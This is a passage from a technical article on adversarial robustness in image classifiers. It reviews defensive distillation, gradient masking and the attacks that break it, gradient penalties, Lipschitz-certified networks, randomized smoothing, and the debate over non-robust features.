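The limits also apply to gradients with respect to the logits, while an attacker changes pixels. The logit gradient for the target class approaches −1, and on an ordinary network it may already be −0.88, as in the digit example. Katzir and Elovici wrote instead that the input gradient for that class reaches an absolute value of 1, typically an increase of several orders of magnitude. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured very large input gradients on distilled networks when they differentiated the log probabilities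 of the wrong classes. But no entry of p − y can be larger than 1, so most of that increase must come from how steeply the logits change with the pixels.

### Adversarial examples on distilled networks

A distilled network is trained differently from an ordinary one, so it isn't just an ordinary network with larger logits. Several experiments have determined whether it still has adversarial examples near its inputs.

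In their short paper, Carlini and Wagner adapted the saliency-map attack by dividing the logits by T and making two smaller changes. On a network distilled at T = 100, the adapted attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% of images, changing 45 pixels on average. They cautioned that they had tuned the changes for distilled networks, but distillation had clearly not made the network harder to attack.

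Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built a stronger attack that avoids the softmax altogether. It searches for a perturbation δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖ + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

The logits here are those of the perturbed image. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second measures how far the strongest other class leads the target t, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds a good value by repeated trials. Because the formula uses differences between logits, its gradient doesn't vanish when a probability rounds to zero. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle defeat this loss too, but the rescaling that distillation causes did not.

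Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried, against both ordinary and distilled networks. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the average L2 length of the perturbation was 1.76 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.33 and 0.60. Carlini and Wagner judged this a marginal benefit. Distillation nearly doubled the length on CIFAR-10, but the corresponding L∞ attack still needed only 0.023 per pixel value on average, less than the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

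They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. In the original tests, the success rate of the saliency-map attack had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and about 0.5% at T = 100, and their own version of that attack showed the same rapid decline. But the average distance to the nearest adversarial example the new attack found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). If distillation had moved the boundaries between classes farther from the images, this distance should have grown with temperature.

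Attackers can also make their images on another network, where the gradient is intact. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the apparent robustness of distilled networks disappeared when they used perturbations from a different model. Carlini and Wagner also transferred perturbations between networks, using ones that gave the target class a large lead, set by the parameter κ. At κ = 20, nearly all of these transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks. Transfer to a distilled network needed κ = 40 to reach 100%.

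Katzir and Elovici themselves describe an earlier transfer experiment, in which untargeted sign attacks on an undistilled substitute fooled a distilled network on most images. They argue that the ordinary version of the network would have misclassified these images anyway, and that distillation only makes it more certain of the wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that distillation leaves the class boundaries roughly where they were, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of complete protection from untargeted attacks.

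Carlini and Wagner, citing Papernot and McDaniel, report that distillation still resisted the fast gradient sign method after they divided the logits by T, and that they could not explain why. Restoring the gradient gives an attacker the right initial direction, but a single large step can still miss on a nonlinear network. In the two-class experiment, at least, the targeted attack succeeded by taking the same direction that a rescaled untargeted attack would have taken.

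### Targeting is not what decides

If rounding is the cause, some targeted attacks should fail on distilled networks and some untargeted ones should succeed. Both happen.

The saliency-map attack is one targeted attack that fails. Papernot and colleagues tested distillation with a version that differentiates the probabilities themselves. The derivative of p_target with respect to its own logit is p_target × (1 − p_target). If p_target is 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, the derivative is just as small and rounds to zero. So the half of the attack that raises the target's probability also loses its gradient, contrary to Katzir and Elovici's explanation.

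The targeted sign attack avoids this because it differentiates the logarithm of p_target, which divides the derivative by p_target. This cancels the tiny factor and leaves 1 − p_target, which is almost 1. In an untargeted attack, the logarithm barely changes the derivative, because the probability it divides by is already close to 1.

Carlini and Wagner add that a version of the saliency-map attack based on logits also fails, because it treats all changes in the logits as equally important. This problem is unrelated to vanishing gradients. If changing a pixel would add 10 to the target's logit but 15 to the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted, the attack rejects the pixel. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.

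Even a targeted attack on the cross-entropy loss can fail. Carlini and Wagner report that one such attack, used by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, made no progress on distilled networks. It worked once they replaced the loss or divided the logits by T. The conflicting results for targeted attacks may be due to differences in software. A program that computes the softmax and the loss together can return p − y directly, with −1 as the target's entry, whereas a program that first rounds p_target to zero has to take the logarithm of zero.

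For untargeted attacks, the clearest evidence comes from a different defence, based on "neural level sets". Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analysed rounding errors in both kinds of attack and designed a loss that rescales the logits at every step. They tested it on 15 CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 budget. The network with the neural level sets defence correctly classified 79.12% of images under an untargeted attack on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but only 40.12% with rescaled logits, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. Rescaling lowered the robust accuracy of the other 14 networks by at most 3.2 percentage points, so most of their robustness in the ordinary test was not an effect of rounding.

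The analysis by Yu and colleagues also covers attacks that have already succeeded. Once a targeted attack reaches its target, the label in the loss matches the current prediction, as it does before an untargeted attack starts to work, and the gradient shrinks as that prediction becomes more certain. This effect depends on the label agreeing with the prediction, which it does not at the start of a targeted attack.

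Other researchers had recognized the numerical problem before Katzir and Elovici. Ross and Doshi-Velez named underflow as the reason the untargeted gradients vanished but could not, according to Katzir and Elovici, explain the difference between the two attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) includes numerical instability among the causes of misleading gradients. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Papernot and colleagues extended defensive distillation to deal with the numerical instabilities of the original method.

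### Why retraining and attacking differ

The general argument does not depend on distillation, so it could be right even if the account of distillation is wrong, and part of it is right. With two classes, the sizes of the untargeted and targeted signals are 1 − q and q. They add up to 1, so a defender who shrinks one enlarges the other. With more classes, at most one label can have a probability above one half, so for every other label the error signal has an entry of at least one half in size.

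A classifier with a softmax and cross-entropy loss therefore cannot have a flat loss for every label. Katzir and Elovici are right that a defence that relies on flattening the loss will leave a strong signal for any attacker who picks a different label. If someone found a way to remove the error signal for every label, gradient descent could no longer retrain the network either.

But retraining and attacking share only the strong error signal at the logits. Retraining then uses the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, while an attack uses their derivatives with respect to the input. The earlier classifier with weights of 0.01 trained well even though its input gradient was almost zero.

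The earlier classifier of 3s and 7s has 784 weight differences that average 0.05 in size, and its gap on some image of a 3 is 2. A second classifier has a weight difference of 0.05 at only 40 pixels and zero everywhere else. If the same image has full ink at all 40, the second classifier's gap is also 2 (40 × 0.05).

Both classifiers give this image the same probabilities, so for the label "7" they have the same error signal, (+0.88, −0.88). The weight gradient is the error signal multiplied by the image, so it is also the same, and a step of retraining changes the logits by the same amount in both. But an attacker can close the gap between the logits in the first classifier by changing each pixel by 0.051, while in the second the attacker has to change each of the 40 pixels by 1, which erases the ink completely.

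If the argument from retraining were valid, these two classifiers would have to be equally easy to attack. Whether a classifier like the second could be accurate on real digits depends on the images and on what training produces, and we can't determine it from the shape of the loss.

The comparison with relabelled classes has the same weakness. A network can adapt to two swapped labels by exchanging the corresponding rows of weights and biases in its last layer. Every earlier layer can stay the same, including the features that determine how the network responds to small changes in an image. The network could therefore learn the new labels even if its logits barely reacted to any perturbation within the budget. Training also has no counterpart to the perturbation budget. Gradient descent can move the weights as far as necessary over thousands of steps, while the attacker has to work with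 fixed weights and stay within ε of the original image.

Adversarial training is a practical counterexample. One network that Yu and colleagues tested correctly classifies 91.10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 65.87% under AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks. The network is far from blocking all targeted attacks, but gradient descent trained it successfully.

### Training first and stopping learning afterwards

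Katzir and Elovici suggested a way to avoid the tradeoff. A network needs to learn only during training, so they proposed that researchers look for ways to train it normally and then impede further learning without reducing its accuracy.

The difficulty is that an adversarial example depends only on the function the finished network computes. If x + δ is misclassified when training ends, it will stay misclassified as long as the network's labels don't change, whatever happens to the gradients. Freezing the weights makes no difference, since a white-box attack already holds them fixed.

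An easy way to carry out the proposal is to replace the softmax, after training, with a rule that outputs 1 for the class with the largest logit and 0 for the rest. Accuracy stays the same. Very small changes to the weights or pixels now almost never change the output, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't train the network any further. But every adversarial example still works. A white-box attacker can ignore the new rule and compute gradients from the logits, and a black-box attacker can still craft adversarial examples on a substitute model.

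Defensive distillation is a milder version of the same idea. Setting the temperature to 1 after training removes most of the gradient on correctly classified images, and with it most of what the network could still learn from them, but it doesn't change any predictions. A defence that removes the perturbations themselves has to change the predictions for images within the perturbation budget that the network now gets wrong.

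## Hiding the input gradient and making it small

A defender can make the input gradient useless to an attacker while leaving the network about as easy to fool as before, which researchers call gradient masking. Defensive distillation mostly did this. A defender can also train a network whose outputs actually change little when the pixels change. Both kinds of network can pass a weak test, but researchers need the second kind to find out whether a network that resists targeted attacks can still learn.

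### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masking. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the seventh partly, under the conditions set in the original papers. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their reported robustness held up.

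Masking came in three kinds. One is the "shattered" gradient, which is missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative or because of rounding errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves all ten digits unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Its inventors wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported a robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% when they added adversarial training.

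Random gradients come from defences that involve chance. One of the nine randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw gets a direction that may not work for the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations. PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. This took so many steps that the product of their derivatives became almost zero or extremely large. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

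### How attackers manage without the gradient

An attacker can find adversarial examples without a usable gradient from the defended network. If a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the digit classifier, the input gradient becomes zero almost everywhere. But an attacker can ignore the rounding and push each pixel by 0.051 in the direction given by the weights, as before. If the original pixel values are spread evenly between the tenths, about half of the rounded values change by 0.1 and the rest stay the same. The gap between the logits therefore still shrinks by about 2, as it did without the rounding.

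Athalye and colleagues turned this trick into a general attack. They run the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the step's output is roughly the same as its input, they treat its derivative as 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack recomputes it many times, and the errors hurt the attack less than having no gradient direction would. The attack cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding from 50% to 0%, and that of PixelDefend from 46% to 9%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, less than adversarial training alone.

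Against defences that use randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. This cut the accuracy of the network with random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0%. The attack on Defense-GAN, which reconstructs each image with a generative model, succeeded only partially, fooling the classifier on 45% of MNIST images.

An attacker can also use another network's gradient. Adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 67%, although the inventors' white-box attack had left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the inventors should have realized from this result that their white-box attack was failing.

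Query-only attacks such as Square Attack need no gradient at all. They take many more queries than gradient-based attacks, but a zero derivative or a long computation does not stop them.

Athalye and colleagues list several other symptoms of masking, though none of them appears in every case. One is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. Another is that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. A third is that an attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, when the attacker could substitute a picture of something else.

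Rounding can make a gradient inaccurate well before the gradient reaches zero. Yu and colleagues, whose rescaled loss exposed the weakness of the neural level sets defence, compare the largest rounding error a number format allows with the size of the gradient. They put the largest error at 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers. If a network's logits differ by 10, the untargeted error signal is about 0.000045. Assuming the gap between the logits changes at a rate of 1, the largest rounding error is then about 0.3% of the signal in 32-bit arithmetic and more than twenty times the signal in 16-bit arithmetic.

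### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification combines randomness with a long computation. The defender adds enough noise to an image to mask any adversarial perturbation, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, and classifies the cleaned image. In theory, the diffusion model returns a natural image, so the perturbation shouldn't remain.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) attribute much of the apparent robustness to faulty gradients and lenient tests. Computing an exact gradient requires all the intermediate images, which take too much memory to store, so attack programs recompute them during the backward pass. Kassis and colleagues found errors in all the earlier implementations. In some, rounding probably made the recomputed steps use slightly different time values from the originals. Others averaged over too few random draws or left out some of the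 ways the input affects the result.

They repaired the gradient and attacked DiffPure, a leading version of the defence, on 256 CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 budget. The classifier was right on all ten randomly purified copies for only 17.19% of the images, compared with 36.91% in an earlier study that used a similar attack. This test is harsh because one misclassified copy counts as a failure, but 89.06% of the images passed it without an attack. Robust accuracy was 39.45% when the label was chosen by a vote across the ten copies.

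An ordinary network would classify almost no images correctly under attack at this budget, so some of DiffPure's robustness is real. Kassis and colleagues also defeated the vote with smooth, low-frequency changes, which left at most 3.13% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. But they limited those changes by visible difference instead of the 8/255 budget, so the result is weak evidence about perturbations within that budget.

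The fall was steeper for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate twice, which standard software doesn't do by default. MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy was originally reported as 92.67%. With the missing derivatives restored, it was 25.78% under a majority vote.

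### Penalizing the input gradient

A defender who wants a less sensitive network can put the input gradient into the training loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez, whose experiments exposed the gap in defensive distillation, did this in the same 2017 paper. They minimized

J(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓ J(x, y)‖²

where λ sets how much a large input gradient costs. Training such a loss requires double backpropagation. The computer first works back from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient, and then differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. Gradient descent is thus reducing the very quantity that, in Katzir and Elovici's argument, learning depends on.

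For years this approach lagged well behind adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, nearly closed the gap on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 J(x, y) + 1.2 (ε / s) ‖∇ₓ J(x, y)‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and s = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixels before they enter the network. The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum times ε is roughly how much the fast gradient sign method would raise the loss. The second term therefore penalizes the damage from a one-step attack without running the attack during training.

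They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on unperturbed images only and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Time per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the computing time. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the two were almost equal, at 72.04% and 72.46%, although the adversarial training had been designed for 4/255.

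A network can reduce this kind of penalty without becoming less sensitive by making its logits very large, as in distillation. But large logits alone would probably not have protected it against AutoAttack, so most of the 51.58% probably reflects lower sensitivity.

Whether the penalty worked depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied at each unit. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with the same penalty. With ReLU units, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. With GELU units, which have a similar shape but no corner, the network trained well and ended up close to its adversarially trained counterpart. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so its second derivative contains no information about how the input gradient will change when a unit switches on, while the second derivative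 of a smooth unit does.

With ReLU, shrinking the input gradient interfered with learning, much as Katzir and Elovici would have predicted. But a small change to the units removed the problem, which would be surprising if the training gradient itself caused it.

These networks started from weights produced by ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can learn ImageNet from scratch under the penalty. Also, the function could still be steep a little farther from the training images, even if its gradient at those images is small.

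### Deriving a certified radius

Limiting how fast the function can change anywhere would remove the second worry. A function is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs, the outputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs. All distances here are measured in L2, so the smallest such L for a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weights. F denotes the function from an image to its list of logits.

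Suppose class a has the largest logit and b is any other class. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ, the list of logits moves by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the two logits changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, in which case a movement of length m changes the gap by √2 m. The gap therefore changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖, and b can't overtake a as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

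r = (z_a − z_b) / (√2 L)

If b is the runner-up, no other class can score higher than a within this radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, also gives the formula for other norms. Once L is known, computing r takes a single run of the network.

In the digit classifier, suppose that every weight difference is exactly 0.05 in size and that the two classes share it equally, as +0.025 and −0.025. Each row of 784 weights then has length 0.025 × 28 = 0.7. The rows point in opposite directions, so the spectral norm is 0.7 × √2 = 0.99. For an image with a gap of 2,

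r = 2 / (1.414 × 0.99) = 1.43

A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 1.43 / 28 = 0.051. This is exactly the change an attacker needed earlier, so the certificate in this example is as large as possible.

Multiplying the logits by 15, roughly as distillation did, raises the gap to 30 and L to 14.85. Both grow by the same factor, so the certified radius is still 1.43, even though rescaling can hide the gradient.

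For a deep network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid value of L, but it is often much larger than necessary. If ten layers can each double the length of a vector, the product is 1,024, and a gap of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.007. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example may be much larger.

### Training with a known Lipschitz constant

The usual solution is to build the network entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers, so that the product is at most 1. ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz when no singular value of its weight matrix exceeds 1, and many designs use orthogonal matrices, which leave every vector's length unchanged.

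Gradient descent can keep weight matrices orthogonal, or close to it, in several ways. A penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights toward orthogonal matrices but usually leaves them slightly off. Another method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. A third removes the part of each gradient step that would break orthogonality and then moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues note that no comparable method exists for convolutional weights, and that standard transformer attention layers are not Lipschitz.

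The restriction doesn't rule out any decision boundary that a network with finite L could have, because dividing all the logits by L makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any labels. The hard part is getting large gaps between the logits afterwards. Training therefore uses a loss that penalizes any lead smaller than √2 ε for the correct class, where ε is the desired radius.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the result with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 gives the correct class a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to remove it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

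### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without restricting the layers. The defender adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_a the probability of the most common label and p_b the probability of the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The label cannot change within an L2 distance of

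r = (σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. It maps 0.5 to 0 and 0.9 to 1.28. Moving the image by a distance d shifts each of these positions by at most d/σ, for any original classifier. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The defender can only estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_a is above about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that the sampling takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that most researchers test smoothing on 1,000 images or fewer.

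Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so many recent versions of smoothing remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. This resembles diffusion purification, but the theorem covers the diffusion model and classifier as a single unit, so an attacker gains nothing by manipulating the diffusion model. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a pretrained classifier that was not trained for certification and correctly labels 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images without noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately and returns slightly unnatural images. They trained the classifier on the worst of these images and reported the best certified L2 results for smoothing so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

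### Blocking targeted attacks without losing the ability to learn

Lipschitz-bounded networks are, within their certified radii, a counterexample to Katzir and Elovici's claim. These networks are trained by gradient descent, yet no perturbation inside the radius can change the predicted label. The proof covers every possible attack within that radius, so the result can't be due to a weak attack.

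The two gradients can coexist because the bound applies only to the input. Suppose an attacker picks a wrong label for an image that a 1-Lipschitz network classifies correctly. The error signal is still strong, but its length can't exceed √2. Passing it back through layers that never lengthen a vector gives an input gradient no longer than √2.

If the first layer is fully connected, its weight gradient is at least ‖x‖ times as long as the input gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image with every pixel value at 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 28. Keeping the weight matrix orthogonal removes part of the weight gradient, but the rest is evidently enough for training.

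No network blocks targeted attacks on every image at every budget people care about, so a defender could save the claim by defining "blocking" that way. But the original argument was about the shape of the loss and didn't depend on a budget, so it should rule out small certified radii too.

Software flaws can also make certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers who formally verified a certifier found flaws in a widely used earlier program. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that distance. One risk is that a common method of computing the spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

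### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which it is proven that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under attack. The highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz-bounded networks in 2025 and 2026 mostly come from LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to two billion weights. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal during training and mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some values horizontally or vertically.

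*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for L∞ budgets from methods based on interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit could take while the pixels vary within the budget. The table combines the two sets of results. Its last column gives the largest change the certificate allows if the attacker changes all the pixel values at once, assuming ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

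| Dataset and method | Certified budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change to every pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.95/255 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09/255 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66/255 |
| CIFAR-10, interval bounds | L∞, 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 2/255 |
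| CIFAR-10, interval bounds | L∞, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% | 8/255 |

The radii are small. In an ordinary image file, pixel values are whole multiples of 1/255, so a limit of 0.65/255 is less than the smallest possible change to a stored value. An attacker who changes only a few pixels can change each one by more, up to 36/255 if only a single value changes. Even the largest L2 radius in the CIFAR-10 rows, 0.42, is below the usual budget of 0.5.

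The loss of clean accuracy varies widely. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt comes within a few points of the 95% that an ordinary network reaches, but only with extra training images from a diffusion model. Without them, the best version reached 85.0%. On ImageNet, LipNeXt falls short of the ordinary Swin Transformer's 84.19% by 27 points at the smaller radius and 43 at the larger one. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so the difference between the two ImageNet rows shows how much clean accuracy drops when a network is trained for a larger margin.

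Some of this loss may come from networks that are still too small. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, its clean accuracy on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

The certified accuracy at 8/255 is low because the network itself is not very robust at that budget. Attacks left 35.7% of the images correctly classified, so the certificate understates the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The adversarially trained network that kept 65.87% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget has no certificate, but it is very probably more robust.

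## Predictive features that a small perturbation can reverse

Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard image datasets contain many such features and that attackers exploit them. These features would explain why LipNeXt lost more clean accuracy when Hu and colleagues trained it for a larger radius.

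Learnability here means clean accuracy. The account implies that a robust network has to do without some useful evidence, not that gradient descent will fail to train one.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues stated their definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It might measure how furry an image looks, but a formula that means nothing to a person also counts. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

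E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over images and their labels. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition, but its average under attack is negative, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

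Suppose every pixel of a 784-pixel image is 0.02 brighter than a midpoint in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. One pixel is very weak evidence, but averaging all 784 reduces the noise to 0.1/28 = 0.0036, so the average brightness gives the right class almost every time. Suppose the image also contains a thick stroke whose darkness is 0.3 above its midpoint in one class and 0.3 below it in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The stroke alone gives the right class only 84% of the time.

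Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula for how such features fare under attack. For a linear feature f(x) = a · x / s, where s is the standard deviation of a · x and the data have mean zero,

usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε ‖a‖* / s

‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute values of a for an L∞ budget and the Euclidean length of a for an L2 budget. At a budget of 8/255, the usefulness of the average brightness falls from 0.98 to −0.56, while that of the stroke falls only from 0.71 to 0.63. The brightness is therefore a non-robust feature, and the stroke is a robust one.

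The ordinary loss does not favour the stroke. If the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean shift divided by its variance. The weight is 0.3/0.09, or about 3.3, for the stroke and 0.02/0.0000128, or about 1,600, for the brightness. The brightness dominates the decision, so an attacker can reverse the decision by reversing the brightness shift.

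Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this model, with two normally distributed classes. The classifier is vulnerable along directions in which the data vary very little, because a step that is short by the attacker's measure is long compared with the natural variation. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker penalized for the length of the perturbation does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. In the same model, adversarial training acts as if the data varied more in the low-variance directions than they do, which reduces the weight the classifier gives those directions.

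Real features of this kind are harder to identify. Goh looked for them in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the main patterns of variation in the pixels as candidates. No single pattern stood out as both useful and non-robust, but a sum of many weak, non-robust ones did.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Suppose we combine a robust, useful feature with a useless feature that an attacker can easily change. With enough of the useless feature, the mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the robust part. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every dataset has features that satisfy it. Both comments were among six responses to the paper published in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal. If they are right, we learn little from the existence of non-robust features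 in this formal sense, and the case depends on the experiments.

### Filtering the training images

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random and changed it by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to minimize

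‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

where x′ is the image being changed and g(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer. These values are the features that the network's final, linear step uses to choose a class. The finished image x′ got the label of x.

The new image therefore matches x in the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the randomly chosen image, whose class is unrelated to the new label, so they should be useless for prediction. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. They also tried starting from noise instead of a random image.

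They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, filtered with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
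| The same, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary training, filtered with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| The same, starting from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to about 48%. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered it by no more than two percentage points, although the experiment predates AutoAttack. Replying to comments in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) call the filtered set a counterexample to any claim that a component of training, such as SGD or the ResNet design, causes vulnerability regardless of the data. The result also counts against Katzir and Elovici's argument, because every ordinary training run used the same loss, so its shape cannot determine how vulnerable the network becomes.

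Most of the fall in clean accuracy from 95.25% to 85.40% probably comes from making the artificial images, not from losing the non-robust features. The control network, which kept those features, also fell to 87.68%, a drop of about eight points.

Networks trained on the filtered images are also much less robust than adversarially trained ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured robustness to L∞ perturbations. At a perturbation size of 3/255, the network trained on filtered images correctly classified 42.2% of attacked images. At the usual 8/255, it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

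Researchers disagree about why a network trained on images filtered to keep robust features can still be attacked. According to Crawford and colleagues, Li and colleagues suggested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that robust features alone aren't enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues think the filter lets fragile features through. When they applied the same filtering procedure to the new network, the resulting images looked like those from an ordinary network, so it had apparently gone back to using fragile features. If a robust feature is built from many fragile ones, a new network trained on the filtered images can learn the fragile parts without combining them in the robust way. The visual comparison is fairly weak support, but the successful attacks on this network also tended to affect separately trained networks, as we would expect if the attacks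 changed features the networks share.

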